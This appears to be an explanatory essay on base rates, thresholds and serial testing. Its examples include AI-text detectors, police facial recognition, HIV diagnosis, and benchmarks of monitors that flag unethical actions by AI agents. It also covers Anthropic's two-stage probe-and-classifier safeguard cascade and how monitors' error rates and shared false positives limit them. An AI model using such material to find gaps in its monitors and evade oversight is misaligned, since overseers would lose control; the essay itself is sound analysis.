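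The PPV rose as AI use spread. If nobody used AI in 2021, every flag that year was wrong. In 2025, GPTZero's high-confidence label flagged 56% of applicants. If its false-positive rate was still 0.8%, at most one in 70 of those flags was wrong.

Isley and colleagues could not measure sensitivity because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. But in 2025, GPTZero's strict label flagged 56% of applicants and Pangram's flagged 46%, and false positives are far too rare to explain the ten-point gap. Either Pangram missed many AI-written essays that GPTZero caught, or the two programs use different cutoffs between "AI" and "mixed".

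The false-positive rates are accurate only if applicants in 2022 wrote their own essays. GPTZero's strict rate per applicant rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 1.4% in 2022, and a few applicants may already have been using AI. Leaving out one essay question lowered the 2022 rate to 0.8%. Only a handful of applicants were involved, so chance could explain some of that difference, but a detector may well err more often on some essay questions than on others.

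### Why test cases must resemble real ones

A detector's measured error rate applies to the kind of cases it was tested on. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector.

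Liang's team traced much of the problem to perplexity, a measure of how hard a sequence of words is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to be predictable, so several early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people writing in a second language often use common words and familiar constructions, so their text is predictable too. When the team asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the detectors' average flag rate fell to 11.6%.

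Schnell cautions that these figures may not hold for current detectors. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or people who had taken an English-language test. Schnell also reports that a team led by Jiang built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no disadvantage for non-native writers. All three results can be true because they come from different detectors and different essays.

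Even the file format can affect a detector's labels. Isley and colleagues converted each application to plain text and removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting. This cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, including 865 that went from AI to non-AI. An admissions office that ran the detector on uncleaned text could not rely on an error rate of 0.1% measured on the cleaned version.

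The real cases in a test have to be representative too. In 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested three detectors on 297 passages each of human writing, AI text from simple prompts, and AI text in the style of a particular author. To try to remove clues other than the prose, it deleted titles and headings, shortened GPT-5.5's overlong passages, and cut the last sentences of the others so that those from GPT-5.5 weren't the only ones to end mid-thought. The Decoder reports that the detectors caught almost all the text from simple prompts but missed up to one in five of the passages that imitated a style. In scientific writing they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. A teacher who relied on the result for simple prompts would overestimate how many AI-written lab reports the detector could catch.

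These measurements also go out of date. The University of Kentucky (2026) warns its teachers that detectors' effectiveness changes as companies release and update language models, often within much less than a semester. The false-positive rate can also change if the vendor retrains the detector or people start writing differently. Old human essays are useful for checking a new version of a detector, but not for measuring how it performs on current student writing.

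### Writers whom detectors wrongly flagged

NPR interviewed Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who had sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as AI-written. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and believes the flags are why she didn't get the job. The client told NPR that she had chosen another writer for experience and fit.

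In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector classified one of them as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to NPR that this may have happened because many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and text from the model's own training data is unusually predictable to it. If he is right, a test on unpublished student essays would not reveal this kind of error, however many essays it included.

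The companies that sell detectors acknowledged to NPR that the tools aren't foolproof. Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, said its detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts, which is a reason to measure error rates for those texts separately. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, said the use of detectors had created an atmosphere like that of a witch hunt. The cases of a few wrongly flagged writers show that a score of 98.7% can be wrong, but they can't show how often detectors err, because nobody has counted the honest texts that passed.

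Schnell discusses what such a percentage might mean. It could be the probability that AI wrote the text, the share of sentences that look AI-written, the text's rank within a reference collection, or a rescaled model score. Even if the vendor intends it as a probability, it depends on a base rate. A vendor that calibrated its score on equal numbers of human and AI texts has built in a base rate of 50%, so the score will be far too high in a class where hardly anyone uses AI.

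### Moving the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but misses more real cases. The next table shows this for the running example. It assumes that the scores of real and harmless cases follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the usual threshold gives 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
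| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 97.5% | 975 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% (usual threshold) | 90% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 698 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 456 | 100 | 82% |

No threshold removes both kinds of error as long as the curves overlap. Schnell gives the limit for a detector that knows exactly how often each possible text comes from a human and from AI, when the two sources are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between the two distributions:

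$$R_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x),P_A(x)\}$$

Here $P_H(x)$ is the probability that a human writer produces text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ is the probability that the AI does. If both could have produced it, even the best possible detector will sometimes be wrong. A better algorithm can approach this minimum error rate but can't go below it without more information, such as a longer text.

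The number of cases reviewers can examine often determines the threshold. Suppose they can examine 1,700 out of every million. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives them 1,697 flags, of which 698 are real cases. With the usual threshold, reviewers who picked 1,700 of the 10,890 flags at random would find only about 140 real cases. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) take this approach to programs that monitor AI systems. They assume that a company has a fixed limit on false positives, and look for the threshold that catches the most misuse within it.

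Engineers should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its error rates on another, because the threshold that performs best on the test cases does so partly by chance. Pramod and colleagues checked this using a score that is higher when monitors flag misuse at the right moment. For one model, the score was about 0.12 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they fixed the threshold in advance on separate cases than when they chose it on the test cases.

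### High scores and borderline scores

A flag records only that a score passed the threshold, but the score itself contains more information. The 10,890 flags in the running example can be sorted by how far above the threshold they fall, using the same bell curves:

| Score | Flags | Right flags | Share right | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the 1% threshold but below the 0.1% one | 9,193 | 202 | 2.2% | about 22 |
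| Above the 0.1% threshold but below the 0.01% one | 1,141 | 242 | 21% | about 270 |
| Above the 0.01% threshold | 556 | 456 | 82% | about 4,600 |

The PPV of 8.3% is an average over these groups. Most flags are in the lowest group, where only about one in 45 is right. The 556 highest-scoring flags contain half of the real cases the detector catches. Reviewers who start with the highest scores will find real cases much faster than those who take flags in order of arrival.

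Schnell's ideal score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, $\log(P_A(x)/P_H(x))$. Each additional point multiplies the odds by the same factor. If AI and human texts are equally common, a text is more likely to be AI-written than human-written when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. In the running example, where the prior odds are 1 to 999, the ratio must exceed 999 for a case to be more likely real than harmless.

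The figures for the top group are also the least certain, because they depend on the bell curves still fitting far from the centre, where there are few harmless cases to check them against. To confirm a false-positive rate below 0.01%, engineers would need to test 30,000 harmless cases and find none in that group. Unusual harmless cases, such as Shane's published book, can get very high scores for reasons that a bell curve doesn't capture.

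### Why balanced benchmarks mislead

Developers often test detectors on benchmarks, which are standard sets of labelled cases, with equal numbers of real and harmless ones. They then report precision (the PPV), or the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (sensitivity):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The running example's detector has an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced set. In the pool of a million cases, its F1 falls to 0.15 because precision drops from 98.9% to 8.3%.

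Indiscriminate flagging also scores fairly well on a balanced set, where half the cases are positive. A detector that flags every case has perfect recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 0.667.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict, from the first steps of an AI agent's work, that the work will end in an unethical action. Its researchers reported F1 on balanced data and then used Bayes' theorem to recalculate precision for a base rate of 8%:

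| Model used as the monitor | F1 on balanced data | Share of unethical cases missed | Precision at an 8% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 32% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table and the lowest precision. Its figures imply a false-positive rate of about 14%, which barely lowers its F1 when half the cases are real. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be about 0.6%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, scored an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same as it would get by flagging everything. That score is well above the 0.455 of gpt-oss-120B, whose flags would be right nine times out of ten at the 8% base rate.

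The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed no more than 25% of unethical cases and had a precision of at least 70%. None of the monitors they tested met both conditions. They took the 8% from the share of malicious requests among real users' queries and acknowledged that AI agents may misbehave at a different rate.

GPT-5.4's precision of 100% means that it flagged no harmless cases in the test. But even if the test included 1,000 harmless cases, the rule of three implies that its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. Precision would then still be at least 95% at a base rate of 8%, but could be as low as 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

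Pramod and colleagues rejected F1 for their October 2026 benchmark because misuse is rare in the real world but common in a dataset built to study it. They instead reported recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on the share of harmful cases in a benchmark, so the results can be compared fairly across benchmarks with different base rates. This measure also shows when a monitor is unusable. In one of the benchmark's two categories of misuse, one monitor flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts at every useful threshold, so it had no recall to report within the 10% limit.

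But 10% is a very generous limit for a rare target. One of the better monitors caught 94% of harmful transcripts in the other category within that limit. In the running example's pool, a monitor with those rates would raise 940 right flags and 99,900 wrong ones, for a PPV of about 0.9%. Its recall could also be much lower at a limit of 0.1%. The benchmark is too small to measure this, since it has 583 harmless transcripts in one category and 947 in the other. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, the upper limits on its false positive rate would be about 0.5% and 0.3%.

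Anyone comparing detectors for a rare target should therefore ask for the recall at the false-positive rate they can tolerate, and for the number of harmless cases used to measure that rate. They can then calculate the PPV for their own base rate.

### Police facial recognition

Police forces use live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes its use in Cardiff during the 2017 Champions League final. The software scanned about 170,000 people and raised 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false. That is a false-positive rate of about 1.4% and a PPV of 7%. The 173 correct alerts were about 0.1% of the people scanned, so the result is very close to the running example.

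London's recent figures are different. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. According to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force scanned more than three million faces in that period, with a false-alert rate of 0.0003%, or about ten false alerts. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 99% of alerts were right.

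| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiff, 2017 | about 170,000 | 173 | 2,297 | 1.4% | 7% |
| London, 2024–25 | over 3 million | at least 962 | about 10 | 0.0003% | at least 99% |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0% |

London had about one arrest for every 3,100 faces, so the target may well have been rarer there than in Cardiff. London's PPV was high because its false-positive rate was about 4,500 times lower. Most of a detector's flags can be right even when the target is rare, provided that the false-positive rate is far below the base rate.

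The last row comes from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The figures are for a British Transport Police pilot. The false-positive rate was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the only alert was wrong. At the rate of arrests elsewhere in London, 330,000 faces would have produced about 100 correct alerts. Either very few people on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the system missed them.

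### How the police count false alerts

The London and Manchester police publish a record of each deployment, with columns that divide both true and false alerts into "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". An unconfirmed true alert is presumably one that officers thought was correct but did not verify by stopping the person.

The first four deployments in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covered about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts. The force counted 32 as confirmed true, one as unconfirmed true and none as false. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists six deployments between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, with about 116,000 faces and 55 alerts. The force counted 52 as confirmed true, three as unconfirmed true and none as false. Even if every unconfirmed alert was false, the PPV was 97% in London and 95% in Manchester.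 How the police count unconfirmed alerts therefore makes little difference here, but it could matter a great deal if officers stopped fewer people and left more alerts unconfirmed.

A "false-alert rate" also needs a stated denominator. The 0.0003% for London is a share of the faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate would be up to about 1%. In Cardiff, false alerts were 1.4% of faces and 93% of alerts, so a force could truthfully report either number as the false-alert rate for the same deployment.

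The definition of a true alert matters more. An alert counts as true if the person is on the watchlist, whether or not there is a reason to arrest them. In the four London deployments, 15 of the 33 alerts led to an arrest, four led to some other outcome and 14 led to no action. If only alerts that led to a justified arrest count as true, the PPV is at most 45%. Big Brother Watch (2025) disputed the claim that London's police use the cameras to find serious wanted criminals. That objection is about who is on the watchlist, so it is compatible with the very low rate of mistaken identity.

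Ten false alerts are too few to show reliably whether errors fall equally on different groups. BBC News reports that eight of the ten involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, and that the force called the imbalance statistically insignificant. Its significance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half the people scanned were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If a third were Black, the figure would be about 0.3%.

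None of these figures give the sensitivity, because nobody counted the people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. A high PPV doesn't imply high sensitivity. With London's false-positive rate, the running example's detector would raise only about three wrong flags in a million cases. Its PPV would be 99.7% if it caught 900 of the 1,000 real cases, and still 97% if it caught only 100.

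## Adding a second test

London's police reached a PPV of at least 99% with a single detector because it raised only about three false alerts per million faces. Few detectors come close to that. Institutions whose detectors make more mistakes often use serial testing, in which a second test examines only the cases the detector flagged.

Suppose engineers send the running example's 10,890 flags to another automated test, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. This test is worse than the detector and would raise 49,950 wrong flags if it examined all million cases. But in the pool of flagged cases the base rate is already 8.3%. The second test flags 810 of the 900 real cases in that pool. If it errs independently of the detector, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones:

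| Stage | Real cases left | Harmless cases left | PPV | Sensitivity so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 90% |
| After the second test | 810 | about 500 | 62% | 81% |

The odds form gives the same answer. The second test's likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying odds of 90 to 999 by 18 gives 1,620 to 999, or a probability of 62%.

Engineers could also reduce wrong flags to 500 by raising the detector's threshold. With the bell curves from the previous section, that would lower its sensitivity to about 62%, compared with 81% for the two tests together. Adding the second test works better because it provides new information about each case.

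### Requiring both tests or accepting either

In serial testing, a case counts as positive only if both tests flag it. Parallel testing usually means the opposite rule, under which one flag from either test is enough. With independent errors, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
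| Both tests must flag | 81% | 0.05% | 810 | about 500 | 62% |
| Either test may flag | 99% | 5.95% | 990 | about 59,440 | 1.6% |

Accepting a flag from either test finds 90 more real cases than using the detector alone, but adds about 49,000 wrong flags. For a rare target, this is worthwhile only if missing a case is extremely harmful.

When the target is common, accepting a positive from either test can be the better rule. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) simulated both rules for COVID-19, assuming a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity and a laboratory PCR test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. In a hospital population of 100,000 people with 20,000 infections, requiring both positives found 12,600 infections and produced 48 false positives. Accepting either found 19,400 infections and produced 3,952 false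 positives, so its PPV was still 83%. If only 50 of the 100,000 people were infected, as at a border checkpoint, the PPV would be about 34% when requiring both positives and 1% when accepting either.

The order of the tests doesn't change which cases pass both, so it doesn't affect accuracy. It does affect cost. If the first test costs $c_1$ per case and flags a share $f_1$ of them, and the second costs $c_2$, the average cost per case is

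$$c_1+f_1c_2$$

Everyone takes the first test, so it should normally be the quicker one. In the hospital simulation, giving the rapid test first reduced the number of people who needed the slow PCR test from 100,000 to 16,400.

The first test should also be sensitive, because the second can't catch cases that the first one missed. A false positive at the first stage leads to only one more test, so engineers can set a looser threshold there. In the running example, the detector has a sensitivity of 97.5% when its threshold is loose enough to flag 5% of harmless cases. The two tests together would then catch 88% of real cases, but the second test would have to check 50,925 cases and would wrongly flag about 2,500 harmless ones. Engineers would have to make the second test stricter to keep the PPV at 62%.

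### When two tests make the same mistakes

These figures all assume conditional independence. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) defines this as the absence of any link between two pieces of evidence once the truth is known. Two good tests will agree on most cases because both respond to whether the target is present. The PPV depends on whether they agree more often than chance would produce among harmless cases alone.

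Suppose the second test flags 40% of the harmless cases that the detector wrongly flagged, instead of 5%. Then 3,996 harmless cases remain alongside the 810 real ones, and the PPV is only 17%. A flag from the second test has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 (90% divided by 40%) instead of 18.

The second test can wrongly flag many of the detector's false positives and still have an overall false-positive rate of exactly 5%. Those cases make up only 1% of harmless cases, and the test flags 4.6% of the rest. Engineers who measured each test separately, however carefully, would expect a PPV of 62% and get 17%.

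Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, give formulas that allow for this kind of dependence:

$$Se_{\text{serial}}=Se_1\,Se_2+\text{Cov}_{Se}$$

$$Sp_{\text{serial}}=1-\big[(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)+\text{Cov}_{Sp}\big]$$

$Se$ and $Sp$ are each test's sensitivity and specificity. $\text{Cov}_{Se}$ is a covariance, the share of real cases that both tests flag minus the share that both would flag by chance. $\text{Cov}_{Sp}$ is the same difference for harmless cases. If both covariances are zero, the tests are conditionally independent.

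In the running example, chance alone would make both tests flag 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of harmless cases. With 40% overlap they flag 0.4%, so $\text{Cov}_{Sp}$ is 0.0035. That corresponds to a correlation coefficient of only 0.16. Two tests can look almost unrelated by that measure and still share enough false positives to spoil the result:

| Share of the detector's false positives that the second test also flags | Harmless cases left | PPV |
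| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (independent) | 500 | 62% |
| 10% | 999 | 45% |
| 20% | 1,998 | 29% |
| 40% | 3,996 | 17% |
| 90% | 8,991 | 8.3% |

At 90% overlap the second test is useless, because it removes real and harmless cases in the same proportion. Even at 40%, it is no better than raising the detector's threshold. With the bell curves, the detector alone could reach a false-positive rate of 0.4% with a sensitivity of 83%, slightly better than the 81% for the two tests together. Adding a weak second test that shares the detector's errors may therefore be an unnecessary expense.

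Dependence among real cases helps serial testing, because fewer real cases drop out at the second stage if both tests tend to catch the same ones. At best, all 900 would remain, but 3,996 harmless cases would remain too, so the PPV would rise only from 17% to 18%. The same dependence hurts parallel testing, because the second test finds few of the real cases that the detector missed.

### Where shared errors come from

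Tests share errors when they depend on the same evidence. Two classifiers that see only the text of a message both lack any context that would have explained it. If they share training data, they may have learned from the same mislabelled examples. Some harmless cases are also hard to classify. For example, if Janelle Shane's published book was falsely flagged because its text is predictable, another detector that measures predictability would be poor confirmation.

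Some of the clearest measurements come from HIV tests. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, ran eight rapid tests on blood samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa. A more thorough laboratory procedure had classified 1,474 of these samples as HIV-negative. The Determine test wrongly reacted to 124 of them, and the Vikia test to 61, or 4.1%. If their errors were independent, Vikia would have reacted to about 5 of Determine's 124 false positives. It reacted to 46, or 37%, close to the 40% in the running example.

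Errors also overlapped beyond that pair. Of the 1,474 negative samples, 21 tested positive on four or more of the eight tests. If the errors had been independent and occurred at the same rates, about one sample would have tested positive on that many.

Kosack and colleagues suggest that one cause is that different products use the same antigens (the viral proteins that antibodies bind to), as manufacturers increasingly relabel each other's tests. Antibodies from another source can also react with the test. *A Commitment to HIV Diagnostic Accuracy* adds user error and manufacturing faults, which can affect several tests if the same person performs them all.

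The study probably overstates how often these tests err in an ordinary clinic. Its samples included every inconclusive result from the six sites, so they over-represented difficult cases. The study may also overstate the overlap, but a ninefold excess is hard to explain by sampling alone.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure shared errors, engineers need to run both tests on the same cases. The quickest way is to collect cases that the detector is known to have flagged wrongly and run the second test on them. In the running example, the second test will also flag about 5 in 100 of these cases if the two tests are independent, or about 40 in 100 if the true overlap is 40%.

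A hundred such cases are enough to tell those two situations apart, but not to predict the PPV precisely. If 5 of 100 pass, the true share could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%, and the PPV from 83% down to 42%. Finding no overlap can also be uninformative when the tests produce few false positives. In Kosack and colleagues' data, the SD Bioline and Stat-Pak tests shared no false positives, but they had only 43 and 10, respectively, so the overlap expected by chance was only about 0.3 samples.

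This method requires a reference standard to show which flags were wrong. When there isn't a good one, statisticians can use a latent class model, which treats each case's true status as unknown. They then find the base rate, error rates and covariances that best explain how often each combination of results occurs.

Mathevon and colleagues did this for paratuberculosis, an intestinal disease, in 1,197 sheep without obvious symptoms. They used two blood tests for antibodies and a PCR test for bacterial DNA in faeces. Both blood tests were positive for 59 sheep. If the blood tests were independent, both would have been positive for about 37 sheep at most, even if every animal had been infected, because the researchers estimated their sensitivities at only 17% and 18%. The best-fitting model included shared errors between the two blood tests, as expected, and also between the blood tests and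 the PCR test.

When Mathevon and colleagues assumed that the PCR test erred independently of the blood tests, their estimates of sensitivity and specificity rose, but the model fitted the data less well. A model that doesn't allow for shared errors attributes all agreement between tests to accuracy. Latent class models also depend on other assumptions, such as equal accuracy in every flock, so they are a substitute for a reference standard only when none is available.

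### How many positive results are enough

Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derived a formula for the number of positive results needed to reach a chosen PPV. In terms of odds, it is

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(\text{target odds}/\text{prior odds})}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})}\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The formula follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, provided the test results are independent.

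A PPV of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from 1 to 999, the odds have to grow by a factor of 19 × 999, or 18,981. The detector's likelihood ratio is 90, so the formula gives 9.85/4.50, or 2.19, which rounds up to three:

| Positive results required | Real cases left | Harmless cases left | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 810 | about 100 | 89% |
| 3 | 729 | about 1 | 99.9% |

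The formula leaves out the real cases that the tests miss, which by the third result make up 27% of all real cases. If the tests differ, one can multiply their likelihood ratios until the product reaches 18,981. The detector and two independent tests like the second one would be enough, since 90 × 18 × 18 is 29,160.

Repeated positives lead to near-certainty as long as the test's likelihood ratio is above 1, whatever its sensitivity. For example, a test that flags 40% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones multiplies the odds by 40 with each positive. Balayla is therefore mistaken in stating that the sensitivity must be above 50%.

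The bigger problem is that the second result may not be independent of the first. An ordinary classifier gives the same input the same score each time, so the second result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no information. Balayla warns that a medical test repeated soon afterwards under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may not give an independent result either. He recommends using a different test where one exists. Testing again later can also help if there is new evidence by then.

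Repeating a test removes errors that vary from one run to the next, such as a mislabelled sample, but not errors that come from the case itself. Suppose 10% of the detector's false positives have a lasting feature that triggers it every time. Those 999 harmless cases will stay flagged however often the engineers repeat the test. Even if every flagged real case also stayed flagged, the PPV could not rise above 47%.

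### Three positive results for HIV

Health workers who diagnose HIV with rapid tests use serial testing all over the world. A wrong positive diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong treatment, so WHO wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be right. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) recommend tests with at least 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If such tests err independently, the PPVs are:

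| Prevalence among people tested | Two positive results | Three positive results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

Two positives meet the target when prevalence is above about 3.9%. According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, WHO adopted HIV testing strategies in 1997 that required two positives where national prevalence was 5% or higher and three where it was lower.

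National prevalence later became a poor guide to the base rate among the people tested. As treatment spread, people with HIV lived longer, which kept prevalence high, but most of them already knew their status. WHO (2019) projected that in 2025, 8.4% of adults in Malawi would have HIV but only 1.5% of tests would be positive. Under the old rule, Malawi would have kept using two tests, and the pair's PPV would have fallen below 97%.

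WHO therefore encouraged countries to require three positive results once the share of positive tests fell below 5%, and allowed countries above that level to continue with two. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) describes the policy more strongly, as a recommendation that every country require three regardless of prevalence. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) kept the three-test strategy.

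The procedure can end in a negative, positive or inconclusive result. A negative first test gives a negative diagnosis. Three positives on three different products give a positive diagnosis. If the first two tests are positive and the third is negative, the result is inconclusive and the person should return in 14 days. If the first test is positive and the second is negative, the health worker repeats the first test. The diagnosis is negative if the repeat is negative, and the result is inconclusive if the repeat is positive.

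The inconclusive category saves most of the real cases that strict serial testing would lose. WHO's 2023 note gives modelled results for 100,000 people, of whom 1% have HIV:

| Outcome | Two positives required | Three positives required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive diagnoses | 47 | 1 |
| False negative diagnoses | 10 | 12 |
| Inconclusive results | 41 | 87 |
| PPV | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Cost | $365,198 | $366,830 |

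The third test prevents 46 wrong positive diagnoses but leads to two more missed infections and some return visits. It adds only 0.4% to the cost because so few people reach it. The two-test PPV is slightly lower than the 96.1% calculated above because people with repeatedly conflicting results take a third test, which produces a few more false positives.

Some programmes have used the third test as a tiebreaker when the first test is positive and the second negative. They therefore accept a positive from either of the later tests. With the same error rates, this would lower the PPV to 98.5% at 5% prevalence and 93% at 1%. WHO advises against tiebreakers, citing a study in which they accounted for 123 of 129 false positives.

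### Do WHO's assumptions hold?

WHO's 99.9% assumes that each test has a specificity of at least 98% and that the tests err independently. At two of the six sites Kosack and colleagues studied, all but one of the candidates for the second and third tests had a specificity below 98%. When they simulated diagnoses from their data, the PPV with two positives ranged from 75.8% to 100%, depending on the site and the tests. In Conakry, Guinea, Determine and Vikia both had specificities of at least 99%, but their shared errors kept the PPV at 98.3%.

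With three positive results, the PPV ranged from 98.7% to 100%. But HIV was relatively common at these sites, where 8% to 37% of clients tested positive, so the same tests could have a lower PPV where HIV is rarer.

It is possible to check how much overlap the three-test rule can tolerate. *The Cost of Not Retesting* assumes that if the first test is wrongly positive, the next has a 20% chance of repeating the error, on top of its usual 2% error rate. That makes 21.6% in all. The PPVs would then be:

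| Errors in harmless cases | Two positives, 5% prevalence | Two positives, 1% prevalence | Three positives, 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tests independent | 99.2% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Second test repeats 21.6% of false positives, third is independent | 92% | 70% | 99.1% |
| Second and third tests each repeat 21.6% | 92% | 70% | 91% |

So the third test can make up for considerable overlap between the first two tests' errors, but only if its errors are nearly independent of theirs. If it shares their errors, the PPV falls well short of WHO's target. *Optimizing HIV testing services in sub‐Saharan Africa* reports a similar modelled PPV, 90.7%, for three tests at 1% prevalence.

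The 70% figure is probably too pessimistic for most programmes. WHO's 2023 note cites a study of Nigerian survey data in which prevalence was 1.4% and two positive results had a PPV of 94%. Independent tests that just met WHO's standards would have reached 97%. The study therefore found about twice as many false positives per correct diagnosis as the simple model predicts. Shared errors, specificities below 98%, or both could explain the difference.

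WHO's advice addresses false positives shared between tests, although its headline figures assume there are none. It tells countries to run a verification study before buying tests, to find three products that share as few false positives as possible. It also recommends that a different health worker retest everyone with a positive diagnosis before treatment starts, ideally at a different site. Retesting catches swapped samples and misread results, but not false positives caused by antibodies that react with the same tests again.

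The choice of the second test matters most when only two positives are required. Kosack and colleagues found that at the two sites with the weakest tests, only combinations with the highly specific Stat-Pak as the second test reached or came near 99%. The order mattered there because the third test was used only when the first two disagreed.

### Anthropic's automated cascade

AI companies have begun to use serial testing on conversations. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its Claude models to stop them from giving information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version.

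The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers Claude produces internally while processing a conversation. Claude produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can screen all traffic. It escalates about 5.5% of conversations to a second stage, where a separate language model trained as a classifier examines both sides of the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses to continue if the result is above a threshold.

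This differs from the running example, where the second test gives its own yes or no. Here a very high probe score can outweigh a borderline classifier score. Combining the scores keeps information that two separate thresholds would discard.

Using a probe as the first stage cuts the cascade's average computation to about an eighth. In an earlier cascade without the probe, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much computation as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, that cascade averaged 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. The probe uses almost no computation, so with 5.5% escalation the average falls to about 0.055 units. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a fortyfold one compared with an older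 classifier that examined everything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% of what running the model requires, down from 23.7% for the original system.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the original system. The improvement is smaller when compared with their later version of the original design, which refused 0.073%. The cascade without the probe refused even less, 0.036%. So the probe mainly helped the system use less compute and made it harder to evade, rather than reducing refusals.

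There is some evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the combination on the same data they used to test it, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

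That evidence is mainly about attacks that the tests miss. It doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier share false positives, which matters most for the PPV when harmful conversations are rare. The two are likely to overlap on harmless scientific questions, and the probe flagged more of those than the separate classifiers did. Engineers could check by measuring how often the classifier also flags the harmless questions that the probe escalates.

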